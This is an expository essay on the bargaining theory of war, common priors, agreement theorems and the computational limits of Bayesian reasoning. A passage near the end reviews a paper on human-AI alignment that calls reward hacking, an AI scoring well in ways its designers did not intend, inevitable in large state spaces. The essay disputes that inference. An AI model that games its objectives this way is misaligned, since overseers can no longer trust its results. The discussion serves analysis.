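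*Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* shows that cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty and that nobody can verify, can also bring about peace when countries are unsure of each other's policy preferences. Cheap talk cannot help our rivals, because each already knows that the other wants the whole prize.

### What better negotiating procedures can achieve

Economists use *mechanism design* to study whether a better procedure, perhaps with several rounds of offers or a neutral third party, could solve the problem. They work out what every possible set of bargaining rules must have in common, given that people will lie when it benefits them.

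In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay apply this method to war and prove that, under some weak conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium with voluntary agreements and zero probability of war.

In the example with a strong or weak A, no procedure can always avoid war if the two are equally likely. Such a procedure would have to give a strong A and a weak A the same average chance of the prize, since otherwise the one with the lower chance would imitate the other. This chance would have to be at least 0.65, or a strong A would fight. But B puts A's chance of winning at 0.5, so B would rather fight than follow a procedure that gives A more than 0.55 on average.

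If the prior probability that A is strong is at least 0.75, B puts A's chance at 0.6 or more and will accept a lottery at 0.65. Peace is then possible under the right rules. If the probability is 0.78, for instance, both sides would accept this lottery if a neutral third party proposed it, but B would risk war by making a low offer if it could make the only proposal. Rules can therefore prevent some wars between rational rivals, but only if the gap between B's estimate and that of the strongest A it might face is at most 0.1, which is again the combined costs of fighting.

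Fey and Ramsay find that uncertainty about the other side's costs is less of an obstacle to peace than uncertainty about its strength. If both rivals know that A has a 0.5 chance of winning but neither knows how much the other would lose by fighting, both can accept an even lottery whatever their costs, so neither has to reveal them.

Even when the risk of war can't be eliminated, communication can reduce it. Return to the case where A is equally likely to be strong or weak, and suppose A tells B which it is before they settle. If A says that it is weak and B believes it, B will give A at most a 0.35 chance of the prize. If A says that it is strong, any settlement must give it at least 0.65. Let w be the probability that talks break down and the rivals fight after A claims to be strong. A weak A that makes this claim gets 0.65 if they settle and 0.25 if they fight, so it tells the truth only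 if

0.35 ≥ 0.65(1 − w) + 0.25w.

This requires w to be at least 3/4. The overall probability of war is then 3/8, compared with 1/2 when B simply makes its best offer. Honesty is possible here only because a claim to be strong usually leads to war, even when it is true.

A mediator who speaks to A in private can do somewhat better. Suppose the mediator follows these rules:

- If A says that it is strong, the mediator proposes a lottery at 0.65 with probability 1/3, and otherwise gives up and lets the rivals fight.
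- If A says that it is weak, the mediator proposes a lottery at 0.65 with probability 1/9 and one at 0.35 with probability 8/9.

When B hears the proposal of 0.65, it cannot tell which report A made. The probability that A is strong is 3/4, so B puts A's chance of winning at 0.6 and is just willing to accept. A weak A gets an average payoff of about 0.383 whether it lies or tells the truth, and a strong A gets 0.65 whichever report it makes. Neither side therefore has a reason to lie or to refuse a proposal, and the probability of war falls from 3/8 to 1/3.

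The mediator has no information of its own and cannot force either side to accept. It helps by occasionally giving a weak A the odds meant for a strong one, which rewards A for admitting that it is weak. B would refuse those odds if it knew that A was weak, so A could not get them by speaking to B directly.

Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani found the same effect in *Mediation and Peace* (2015), where both rivals have private information about their strength. In their model, mediation improves on direct talks when the conflict is intense or the uncertainty is large, because the mediator does not always let a side learn that its opponent is weak. They also found that an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement does no better than a mediator who can only recommend one.

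This is also true in the example. B would agree to arbitration in advance only if it expected at least 0.45, its average payoff from fighting. If a strong A fights with probability w and otherwise gets a lottery at 0.65, a weak A will tell the truth only if its own chance is at least 0.65 − 0.4w. B's average is then at most 0.35 + 0.15w, which reaches 0.45 only if w is at least 2/3, as under the mediator's rules. To keep A honest and get B to agree, the arbitrator must therefore let a strong A fight at least two times out of three, although both sides would prefer a lottery at 0.65 if they knew that A was strong.

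## What happens when the priors differ

The standard protocol and the mediator's rules both assumed that the rivals start from a common prior. Suppose instead that A's prior gives A a 0.8 chance of winning a fight, B's prior gives A only a 0.2 chance, neither rival has private information, and all of this is common knowledge. Under the standard protocol, A announces 0.8, B announces 0.2, and they can repeat these numbers forever without learning anything, because neither knows anything that the other doesn't. A lottery can be acceptable to both only if their combined costs of fighting are at least 0.6 of the prize.

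Economists disagree about whether two rational rivals could ever be in this position.

### The case for a common prior

Harsanyi built a common prior into his models of games with incomplete information in 1967, and economists call this assumption the Harsanyi doctrine. Aumann defended it in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) with the principle, which Fearon also used, that identical information should lead to identical probabilities. "Information" is very broad here. If A's generals are more hopeful than B's because their academy taught them different military history, that teaching counts as information, and their prior is whatever they would have believed without it.

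Defenders of the common prior assumption also make a practical argument. As Hellman recounts, they often say that a model with differing priors can produce virtually any outcome. For example, an economist could explain a war just by choosing two prior probabilities that are far enough apart, whereas explaining it by private information requires saying what each side knew and why that information didn't come out.

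Hanson's argument, in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), concerns where priors come from. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two textbooks each general staff trained on. One textbook leads its readers to give A a 0.8 chance, and the other leads them to give A 0.2. A's staff got the first and B's got the second. Hanson asks what each staff should think about this toss. He requires an agent's prior to be consistent with its beliefs about how the priors arose:

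p_A(E) = p̃_A(E | the priors that A and B were given),

where p̃_A, the *pre-prior*, describes A's beliefs about how the agents came to have their priors. If A's staff accepts that the toss had nothing to do with military strength, the right side has the same value however the coin landed. But A's actual prior did depend on the coin, so it fails the test. To keep its 0.8, A has to believe that its own textbook was more likely to be the hopeful one in worlds where A really is strong. Hanson proves that agents who satisfy the condition and agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

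Tyler Cowen and Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to ordinary disputes in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). They think typical disagreements come partly from random influences on belief and partly from priors that favour each person's own reasoning over other people's. People criticise such priors when they notice them in someone else, so Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that the disputants don't meet a standard they apply to others. Two governments would fit this description if each trusted its own analysts more simply because they were its own.

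Agents with different priors can still follow Bayes' rule, because Hanson's condition is an extra requirement. A can satisfy that condition by claiming that its staff college chose textbooks well and B's did not. The rivals then disagree about their staff colleges, and that dispute might be easier to investigate.

### The case against

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul questioned whether the common prior assumption means anything. Aumann relies on Savage's theory of subjective probability, in which a person's probabilities describe how they would choose between bets. But in most conflicts there was never a time when the parties had no private information. Nobody made choices at that imaginary stage, so it is unclear what it means to say that they had the same probabilities then.

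Aumann replied in the same year that differences in world view come from differences in experience, and that rational people who had shared all their experience would have no reason to disagree. He doesn't need the earlier stage to have happened, because the results on betting let economists define a common prior in terms of present beliefs alone. This seems a good answer to the complaint that the assumption is meaningless, but it doesn't show that rational people must share a prior.

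Morris takes up that point in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). Savage's axioms require each person's choices to be consistent with some probabilities, but they don't determine which ones. They don't determine tastes either, and economists readily accept that two rational people may have different tastes. Morris grants that a common prior helps isolate the effects of information, but adds that some questions in economics are not about information.

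It is also hard to say what someone who had learned nothing would believe. Treating "A wins" and "B wins" as equally likely gives A a 1/2 chance, but splitting the first possibility into "A wins quickly" and "A wins slowly" and treating all three as equally likely gives A a 2/3 chance. A defender of the common prior needs a reason why all rational agents would divide up the possibilities the same way.

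Aaronson ends *The Complexity of Agreement* by rejecting the idea that the common prior is a useful idealisation. His theorem makes this conclusion hard to avoid, because it implies that approximately honest Bayesians with a common prior would usually reach similar estimates after a conversation of moderate length, however much they knew. Political opponents often talk for years without doing so. Dishonesty or poor reasoning could be to blame instead, but the model would still be a poor approximation of most real arguments.

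The arguments for a common prior are therefore better as advice to governments than as a description of them. A general staff that takes Hanson's question seriously has reason to trust its first estimate less. Few staffs seem to take it seriously, and a theory of whether rivals will fight has to account for those that don't.

### How much disagreement a given distance allows

Hellman answered the complaint that anything can happen once priors differ by measuring how far apart they are. The measure depends on present beliefs, and for two agents it works as follows:

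1. Find all the priors that would give A the posteriors it has in each of its cells, and do the same for B.
2. Choose one prior from each set so that the two are as close together as possible.
3. Add up the absolute differences between their probabilities over all states, and divide by two.

The result is the *prior distance*, written λ here. It is zero exactly when a common prior exists.

Hellman proved that if two agents' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors differ by at most λ. The proof is short if the meet has only one cell. A's posterior is then q_A in every state, so every prior that fits A's beliefs gives the event probability q_A. Likewise, every prior that fits B's beliefs gives it probability q_B. Two probability distributions differ on any event by at most half the sum of their absolute differences over the states, so q_A and q_B differ by at most λ.

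If λ is 0.2, for example, the rivals' commonly known estimates differ by at most 0.2, and a settlement lottery exists if their combined costs of fighting are at least 0.2. The rivals with estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 have a prior distance of 0.6, so their disagreement equals the bound.

The agents' original beliefs may matter less than one would expect. In Hellman's example there are eight states. The first agent's prior gave states 1 to 6 a probability of 1/9 each and states 7 and 8 a probability of 1/6 each. The second agent's prior gave states 1 to 4 a probability of 1/16 each and the rest 3/16 each. The first agent's information now divides the states into the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}, and the second's divides them into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each agent considers the states within any one of its cells equally likely. A shared prior of 1/8 for each state would have led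 to the same posteriors, so λ is zero, and the agents cannot have common knowledge of different posteriors even though their priors differed.

A small prior distance also keeps bets small. Hellman points out that if λ is below one in a billion, two agents may have to stake billions of dollars for both to expect to gain more than a few pennies from a bet.

He adds that new information can only reduce the prior distance and, with it, commonly known disagreement. The claim about disagreement needs a qualification, because public news can make an unlikely possibility important, and rivals who agree closely in peacetime may disagree badly in a crisis neither expected. Suppose the rivals agree that a new weapon has a 2 per cent chance of working, and that A's chance of winning is 1/2 if it doesn't. If it does work, A puts its chance at 0.9 and B puts A's chance at 0.1. Their overall estimates are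 0.508 and 0.492, and λ is 0.016. If both then see the weapon work, their estimates move to 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 0.8. Yet λ falls to zero, because a prior that gives the weapon no chance of working fits both sides' beliefs in the cases where it doesn't work and places no condition on their beliefs in the cases where it does. The bound should therefore be recalculated for the states that remain publicly possible.

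### How shared evidence narrows the gap

Evidence that A and B both see might bring their estimates together even if talk can't. Suppose they watch a series of trials, such as military exercises under agreed rules, and A has the same unknown chance of winning each one. A's prior for that chance is Beta(8, 2) and B's is Beta(2, 8), so A reasons as if it had seen itself win 8 trials and lose 2, while B reasons as if it had seen A win 2 and lose 8. Their estimates of A's chance start at 0.8 and 0.2.

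If A wins k of the first n trials, the estimates become

(8 + k)/(10 + n) for A and (2 + k)/(10 + n) for B,

and the gap between them is 6/(10 + n), whatever the results were.

| Trials seen by both | If A wins half, A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The rivals can settle after 20 trials if their combined costs are 0.2, but they need 50 if the costs are 0.1. Stronger priors make settlement slower. If A and B started with Beta(80, 20) and Beta(20, 80), their first estimates would still be 0.8 and 0.2, but the gap after n trials would be 60/(100 + n), and reducing it to 0.1 would take 500 trials.

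Real rivals seldom have 50 comparable trials to watch. If each fight costs the two sides a combined tenth of the prize's value, 50 fights cost five times that value. Wars between the same two countries may be decades apart, with different weapons, allies and commanders, and each war changes the forces that would fight the next. Exercises are cheaper, but countries keep the revealing ones secret. Other countries' wars are easy to observe, but both sides must judge how far the lessons apply to them.

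David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) that if two people agree about which events have probability zero, then as they watch the same sequence of observations, their probabilities for everything still to come in that sequence converge, with probability 1. The two Beta priors meet this condition. But suppose A is certain that its chance of winning each trial is exactly 0.8, and B is certain that A's chance is exactly 0.2. Their probabilities for A winning the next trial stay 0.6 apart, however many results they see. These priors fail the condition because, although both allow every finite list of results, A gives probability zero to winning 20 per cent of the trials in the long run, and B gives probability zero to A winning 80 per cent.

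The theorem is about predicting more observations of the same kind, but the rivals want to predict a war, and they may disagree about how the observations bear on it. Suppose that both start by giving A a 0.5 chance of winning a war, and that they watch border skirmishes until both are sure that A wins 60 per cent of them. A thinks this figure is nine times as likely if A would win a war as if it would lose, so A's estimate rises to 0.9. B thinks A sends its best troops to the border and would win 60 per cent of the skirmishes whether it would win or lose a war, so B's estimate stays at 0.5. They now agree completely about skirmishes but have begun to disagree about the war.

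Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that even vanishingly small uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence can leave a substantial disagreement after infinitely many observations.

Suppose again that A and B have priors of 0.8 and 0.2 for A winning a war. A is nearly sure that the side that would win the war wins 70 per cent of the skirmishes, and B is nearly sure that the figure is 60 per cent. In the long run, A wins 70 per cent. A expected this figure if it would win the war, so it becomes almost certain that it would. B expected A to win 60 per cent of the skirmishes if A would win the war and 40 per cent if it would lose, so the result is 10 points from one prediction and 30 from the other. Suppose the probability B gives to other figures falls off with the square of their distance from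 its prediction. The result is then about (30/10)² = 9 times as likely if A would win the war as if it would lose, however small B's doubts were at the start. B's odds on A winning rise from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a probability of about 0.69. The gap between A and B has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.31, and more skirmishes will not reduce it further.

How certain B becomes depends on the shape of the probability distribution that describes the rivals' doubts. If it were a very narrow bell curve, B would consider a miss of 30 points far less likely than one of 10 and would end up almost as certain as A. The rivals have little evidence about what the shape should be, because their doubts concern results that neither side expected.

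### Whether conversation can produce a common prior

Hellman also proved that enough new information always leads to beliefs that fit a common prior. A refinement occurs each time at least one agent's partition becomes finer. With D states and k cells in total, two agents need at most D − k + 1 refinements, whatever their original priors were. The partitions in the nine-state example have six cells between them, so the limit is four. Finer cells contain fewer states whose relative probabilities the agents could dispute. If each agent learned the exact state, they would have nothing left to dispute and any prior would fit. Hellman doesn't say where the new information comes from.

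Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, tries to supply it through conversation. He wants to know how much communication people and AI systems would need to agree on the goals the systems should pursue. For N agents and M questions, he claims that order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages are enough for (ε, δ)-agreement without a common prior. For two agents and one question, this is order D + 1/(ε²δ²). He obtains the same bound when the agents say only "high", "medium" or "low".

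The agents first announce their current estimates and refine their partitions until some single prior fits everyone's posteriors. They then treat this as their common prior and continue with Aaronson's protocol. D appears because the first stage may take as many refinements as there are states. The term 1/(ε²δ²) covers the second stage, although Aaronson's own bound for two agents has only one factor of δ.

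Suppose the state consists of the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, so that D = 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Ignoring constant factors, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first stage takes over a billion messages and the second takes 40,000 (2,000 by Aaronson's bound). At one message per second, that would take 34 years. The rivals could instead tell each other all the answers they know in at most 60 bits. The bound is not much use for agents who can pool their information this way.

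The theorem also can't be correct as stated. Its proof relies on the claim that as long as the agents disagree, someone's partition becomes finer after a limited number of messages. This is true with a common prior, but without one, the rivals who repeat 0.8 and 0.2 are a counterexample. Their partitions never change, and no common prior ever fits both of them. A different protocol would not help, since they have no private information to exchange. The theorem needs a further condition ensuring that the agents have enough private information and that their messages reveal it.

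#### What it means to find a common prior

When the first stage succeeds, the agents have found a common prior in a limited sense. The new prior gives each agent exactly the posteriors it already has, so they could all accept it as a convenient description of their current beliefs without changing any estimates. But they may not accept the guarantee that they will agree with probability 1 − δ, because that probability is now calculated from the new prior. A might consider that prior a bad guide to which state is true, and so expect the agents to fail to agree much more often than δ suggests.

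If no single prior fits, adopting one means giving up an estimate without evidence against it. Suppose a mediator asks the rivals who start at 0.8 and 0.2 to adopt 0.5, and fighting would reduce each one's payoff by 0.05. An even lottery is worth 0.5 to each, but each expects 0.75 from fighting by its own estimate, so both would refuse.

In the early version of his paper, Nayebi suggests that AI models trained on human data may have priors close to those of humans. This would help with questions the data cover well. In rare situations, however, priors that are close overall can still lead to very different posteriors, as in the case of the new weapon.

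#### Nayebi's lower bounds

Nayebi's general lower bound, mentioned earlier, is on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits and doesn't depend on the priors, but he also gives two bounds that do. Let ν be the sum of the absolute differences between two agents' priors, which is twice Hellman's measure when each agent has a single prior.

For *smooth* protocols, which leave the agents' posteriors no further apart than a certain fraction of ν, he obtains a bound of order MN²(ν + log(1/ε)). He describes this as a strict improvement, but ν is at most 1 in the theorem. When ε is 1/2 or less, log(1/ε) is at least 1 in base 2, so the ν term can at most double the bound.

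His other bound, of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), is much larger. With D = 2³⁰ and ν = 0.4, Dν is about 430 million. This bound applies only if each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor, and if the agents first establish a common prior in a particular way. A plain statement of fact, such as a rival's "We have 400 tanks," breaks the first condition because it rules some states out completely. An announcement in the standard protocol also breaks it.

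Nayebi concludes from these results that nobody can efficiently align AI systems with all human values, and that people should agree on a small set of values instead. The lower bounds grow in proportion to the number of questions, M, as one would expect if the questions are unrelated and the agents have to settle each one separately. But this growth doesn't show how many values would be too many.

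#### Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages

In another version of the model, agents can't calculate their posteriors exactly and have to estimate them. They can evaluate the quantity in question in any state and draw random samples from each other's priors, and their messages contain small random errors. Nayebi proposes a procedure for reaching agreement in this setting, but its running time grows exponentially with D. For two agents with ε = 0.1 and D = 2³⁰, the number of steps would have at least 11 billion digits, again ignoring constant factors.

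With a common prior, the bound no longer depends on D, but it is still very large. Nayebi considers two agents who share a prior, need to agree only within 1/2 with probability 1/2, and must be hard to tell apart from ideal Bayesians. His bound for them is about 10 to the power of 10^13.3 operations. The universe has around 10^80 atoms. These are upper bounds for one procedure, so they don't prove that agreement has to take this long.

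Nayebi proves a lower bound for sampling procedures of this type. If two priors differ only in a state that both consider very unlikely, the agents need on the order of 1/ν samples to notice the difference. If ν shrinks exponentially as D grows, the number of samples grows exponentially. He takes this to show that *reward hacking*, where an AI system scores well in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable in large enough state spaces, and he recommends concentrating tests on the situations where failure would be most harmful. The recommendation is sensible, but the lower bound doesn't show that a system will behave badly in the cases that sampling misses.

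By Hellman's result, our rivals' commonly known estimates differ by at most ν/2, so a tiny ν keeps them close. A tiny ν is a problem only if the rivals might actually be in the unlikely state.

### Wars between rivals with different priors

In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Smith and Stam explain war as a result of differing priors. The countries in their model fight because they have different theories of how war works and so disagree about the likely result. Both learn from each battle, so their beliefs move closer together until they can agree on a settlement.

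In a simple version of this based on the Beta example, the trials are battles, and A's chance of winning the next battle is also its chance of winning the war if the rivals fight to the end. If the two sides would always lose another 0.2 of the prize between them by fighting on, no lottery is acceptable to both until they have fought 20 battles. If they would lose 0.3, 10 battles are enough. Wars therefore last for more battles when the losses from fighting on are smaller. Unlike the explanations based on private information, this one also works if both sides have honestly told each other everything they know.

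Smith and Stam reject the common prior because they think it implies that two countries with the same evidence must have the same beliefs, which is false of real countries. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, reply that it doesn't imply this, since countries with a common prior may see the same event and still have different beliefs because of other things they know.

They give an example with six equally likely states, where A would win in states 1 and 2:

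- A's cells are {1}, {2, 6} and {3, 4, 5}.
- B's cells are {1, 3}, {2, 5, 6} and {4}.

The true state is 2. Both countries have watched a war elsewhere in which a new weapon was used, and both know that this rules out states 3 and 4. A puts its chance of winning at 1/2, and B puts it at 1/3. Both then learn that the state is not 6. A becomes certain that it would win, while B moves only to 1/2. The news widens the gap between their estimates from 1/6 to 1/2. In another example, two countries both start at 1/3, and shared news moves one to 1/2 and leaves the other at 1/3.

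Fey and Ramsay are right that shared evidence can drive beliefs apart even under a common prior. But the disagreement in their example would end if the two sides honestly told each other their beliefs. If A announced that it was certain to win, B would immediately become certain that A would win. In Smith and Stam's model, by contrast, the countries could tell each other their estimates and still disagree. Fey and Ramsay accept that their framework rules out such open disagreement.

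They object more strongly to differing priors as an explanation. They argue that saying countries fight because their priors differ is close to saying that "nations fight wars because they like to". If the difference comes from education, culture or experience, it is a difference in information, and they cite Aumann's reply to Gul to argue that rational countries should then have a common prior. If it comes from none of these, they ask what it represents.

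The charge of circularity is fair if a historian infers the priors from the fact that a war broke out. It is weaker if independent evidence, such as manuals and war plans written years earlier, shows what each side believed. The model then makes predictions that could prove wrong, such as how much fighting it should take before the two sides are ready to settle.

The question of what the priors represent is harder to answer, but calling military training "information" has a consequence that Fey and Ramsay don't discuss. A general staff that treated its training this way would have to ask what it would believe if it had trained at the enemy's academy, and revise its estimate when it learned what the enemy's staff had concluded. If both staffs did this and were honest, the rivals could reach a settlement by talking. If each regards its own doctrine as correct, hearing the other's estimate won't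 change its own, and only evidence that both sides interpret in the same way will bring them closer to a lottery they can both accept.

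## What limited computation changes

Two rivals can disagree even if they share a prior, have the same data and are honest with each other. Suppose rivals A and B have the same computer simulation of the war, with the same figures for forces and terrain. Each run has a number that fixes every chance event, so a given run always ends the same way. Both rivals accept that A's chance of winning is the share of all possible runs that A wins, but there are far too many to try. B has a fast computer and tries runs 1 to 2,500, of which A wins 1,490. A has a slow one and tries only runs 2,501 to 2,525, of which A wins 18.

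If both initially treated every possible share as equally likely, A's estimate is now 19/27, about 0.704, and B's is 1,491/2,502, about 0.596. If each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, the gap of 0.108 is slightly more than their combined loss of 0.10, so no lottery is acceptable to both.

Neither rival has any private information about the world. The partition model cannot represent this disagreement, because its agents know everything that follows from what they know. The result of every run follows from the program and the data, so in that model both rivals would already know the exact share. The bounds on messages and bits have the same limitation, because they count only communication and assume that agents work out at once what each message implies.

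One can stretch the model to fit by adding a state for every possible set of results. A's 25 results and B's 2,500 then count as private information. If each rival knows how many runs the other has tried, A can work out from B's estimate that A won 1,490 of B's runs, and B can work out from A's estimate that A won 18 of A's runs. Both then move to 0.597.

However, in all but one of the added states, the program gives results that it cannot actually give, and an agent with enough time could rule those states out by calculation alone. The rivals also need a common prior over calculations that neither has done. This is reasonable for numbered runs, which resemble random draws, but harder to justify if B has thought of a strategy that never occurred to A, because A has no list of undiscovered strategies to assign probabilities to.

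A distrustful rival can check B's calculations, but B has no comparable way to prove what its spies have seen. If B publishes its 2,500 results, A can repeat 25 of them chosen at random. If B misreported a fifth of the 2,500, A would miss this with probability 0.8²⁵, or less than 0.4 per cent.

### Imitating an ideal conversation

Aaronson asked whether agents with limited computing power could still hold the conversation that the agreement theorems describe. Each agent knows n bits, and the two sets of bits together make up the state. He assumes that the agents can do two things:

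1. Given a complete state, either agent can calculate the quantity in question, here A's chance of winning.
2. For any information that either side might have, both agents can draw random states from the posterior that goes with it.

Aaronson measures how much computation a procedure takes by counting how often it uses these abilities. The second, sampling, is more doubtful because A must be able to sample from B's possible beliefs as well as its own. Aaronson argues that the basic model already assumes A knows what B would know in each state, and that people do something similar when they imagine what someone else might be thinking.

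Agreement alone is too easy a goal, since two agents who ignored all their evidence and both said 1/3 would agree immediately. Aaronson therefore sets a stricter test, in which a referee with unlimited computing power sees the true state and the whole conversation, and tries to tell whether the speakers were ideal Bayesians or limited agents imitating them. The imitation succeeds if the referee's chance of answering "ideal" differs between the two cases by no more than a tiny amount, such as 0.00001.

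#### Why the messages need noise

Limited agents cannot pass this test in the protocols described so far. Suppose A must say "high" if its estimate is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise, and A's exact posterior is 0.5000001. An ideal A always says "high". A limited A averages a random sample of states, and would need about 25 trillion to reduce its typical error to 0.0000001. With a smaller sample it says "low" almost half the time, and the referee notices. Since the posterior can be far closer to the threshold, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with n.

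Aaronson solves this by making the ideal agents less precise too, with everyone using his protocol with noisy messages. Small amounts of noise are more likely than large ones, and for ε = 0.2 the largest possible amount is between 0.004 and 0.005. If sampling error then shifts A's estimate by 0.0001, the probability of any given set of messages changes by at most 0.0001/0.004, or 2.5 percentage points. The referee can therefore no longer rely on a single threshold. Taking more samples makes the difference arbitrarily small.

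The noise is also much smaller than ε, so it barely slows the conversation. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the conversation takes at most 1,000 messages.

#### Why the calculation takes so long

Noise makes A's own messages easy to imitate, but A must also work out what B's messages imply. It does this with a tree of imagined states:

1. Before the conversation, A draws K states consistent with its own information.
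2. For each of them, A draws K states consistent with what B would know there. For each of those, it draws K states consistent with what A would then know, and so on, with one level for each of the R messages.
3. When B sends a message, A uses the lower levels to estimate how likely B would have been to send it in each of the K states at the top. A gives the states weights in proportion to these likelihoods and takes the weighted average as its new estimate.

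The tree contains about K^R states. Errors grow from the lower levels upward, and Aaronson's proof needs a K that is exponential in R² to keep them small. The calculation is then exponential in R³. Since R is about 2/(δε²), this gives the factor 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent.

For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is 1.25 × 10⁸. With the other factors in Aaronson's formula, the number of steps is about e^(7.9 billion), which has about 3.4 billion digits. Even agents who only want to be within 1/2 of each other half the time would need more than 2^36,864 steps.

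#### What "efficient" means here

Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, by which he means that the number of steps does not depend on n. It is the same whether the agents know a thousand facts or a trillion. Computer scientists value such results partly because a much faster method often follows the first one. Aaronson conjectures that the exponent could be reduced from 1/(δ³ε⁶) to 1/(δε²), which is 500 for these rivals. But even 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, is far more steps than any computer could take.

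Pooling would take much less computation. A and B would exchange 2n bits and then calculate A's chance of winning once, using the first of their two abilities. This would be faster than the imitation for any number of facts a government could know. The imitation therefore reduces communication but requires an enormous amount of extra computation, and the theorem gives no reason to expect real agents could carry it out.

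Aaronson points out that his agents need so much computation because they can't sample directly from the states consistent with the messages they have heard. They must sample from their original beliefs and give little weight to most of the samples. He thinks real agents can probably sample directly to some extent. This is plausible, but it assumes that much of the problem is already solved, because an agent that can easily imagine states consistent with a long conversation has already worked out most of what the conversation implies.

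### Hearing from people who have heard from others

Inference can be hard after only a few messages if the messages come from several people with overlapping sources. Suppose the head of A's intelligence service relies on two analysts. The first hears from informants 1 and 2, and the second from informants 2 and 3. Each informant makes a favourable report with probability 0.5 if A would win the war and 0.1 if A would lose. The reports are independent given whether A would win, and everyone starts with a probability of 1/2 that A would win.

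A favourable report multiplies the odds that A would win by 5, and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 5/9. An analyst with one report of each kind therefore still thinks A would probably win, so an analyst with two reports says "win" unless both are unfavourable.

Both analysts say "win". The head of intelligence has to consider the five combinations of reports that could explain this: only informant 2 was favourable, any two of the three were, or all three were. One of these five occurs with probability 0.625 if A would win and 0.109 if A would lose, so the correct posterior is 0.85. Treating the two analysts as independent would count informant 2 twice and give 0.94. Economists call this mistake *redundancy neglect*.

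With 100 informants there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of reports. Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, proved that there is probably no shortcut that always works. The problem they study, GROUP-DECISION, has the following form:

- *Given*: a network showing who hears whom, the common prior, the probabilities of everyone's private signals for each possible outcome, one agent's own signal, and everything this agent has heard so far.
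- *Find*: the announcement that a perfect Bayesian in the agent's place would make next.

All the agents speak honestly at every step, and their signals are independent given the outcome. The first two steps are easy, because agents first announce what their own signals suggest and then add up the evidence from the people they hear. Working out what to announce becomes NP-hard at the third step, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. The problem is NP-hard whether agents announce only the more likely outcome or their full probabilities.

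The proof for the first case uses the overlap between analysts. It starts with any network of points and links, and assigns an informant to each point and an analyst to each link. Each analyst hears the informants at the two ends of their link. If every analyst says "win", every link must have an informant with a favourable report on at least one end. The points assigned to those informants therefore form a *vertex cover*, which is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link.

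In some networks every vertex cover contains at least 99.9 per cent of the points, so nearly all the reports must have been favourable. In others some vertex cover contains only 85 per cent, so the most likely explanation of what the analysts said involves fewer favourable reports. Hazła and colleagues add one more source with unfavourable evidence, strong enough to outweigh the smaller number of favourable reports but not the larger. The head of intelligence should then be almost certain that A would win in the first kind of network and lose in the second.

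It is NP-hard for an agent to tell whether its correct posterior in a given network is close to 0 or to 1. Approximating the posterior is therefore no easier than computing it exactly.

*Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result for longer conversations in which agents announce only the more likely outcome. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in NP. The proof encodes logical statements of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z …", and each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" requires more steps of conversation. The proof uses at most fifty different kinds of private signal.

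#### Whether hardness explains disagreement

The 2018 paper suggests that its result may help explain why honest people disagree despite Aumann's theorem. The evidence for this is limited, because the theorems are about the worst case and the proofs use specially built networks and combinations of signals that are extremely unlikely to occur. Hazła and colleagues leave open whether the problem is hard when the difficult signals are reasonably likely.

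Hard calculations lead to disagreement only if people get them wrong in different ways. Two officials who both neglected the overlap between the analysts would agree on 0.94, even though that isn't the correct posterior.

The theorems do not cover the talks between the rivals, who are only two agents, but they do apply to how each government forms the estimate it brings to the talks. A government can avoid the problem by changing who hears whom. Hazła and colleagues show that the calculation is manageable in *transitive* networks, where each agent directly hears everyone who influences the people it hears. If the head of intelligence also received the three informants' reports, the analysts' opinions would add nothing, and the head could just multiply the odds.

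The number of steps may also be a problem in networks. If every agent can reach every other through the network and all of them announce only the outcome they think is more likely, they eventually make the same announcement or become indifferent. But Hązła and colleagues cite a bound of N·2^N steps for N agents, or about 21 million steps for 20 agents, and say nobody knows whether a better bound is possible.

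### What limited agents disagree about

Suppose the rivals have a common prior but calculate imperfectly, and it is common knowledge that A's estimate is 0.7 and B's is 0.5. By Aumann's theorem, at least one estimate must be wrong. A small change to his proof shows what the rivals must then disagree about.

Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state, as before. Each agent's correct posterior averages to P(E | M) over M, so A's average error over M is 0.7 − P(E | M) and B's is 0.5 − P(E | M). These averages differ by 0.2 for any value of P(E | M).

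An agent that thought its estimates were on average 0.1 too high should lower them by 0.1, so assume that each rival believes its own average error is zero. Since A and B disagree by 0.2 about the war, A must then believe that B's estimates are on average 0.2 too low, and B must believe that A's are on average 0.2 too high.

An average error over M is the same in every state in M, so a spy's report about which of these states is the true one cannot be evidence about that average. The rivals therefore can't explain their disagreement by saying that each knows things about the war that the other doesn't.

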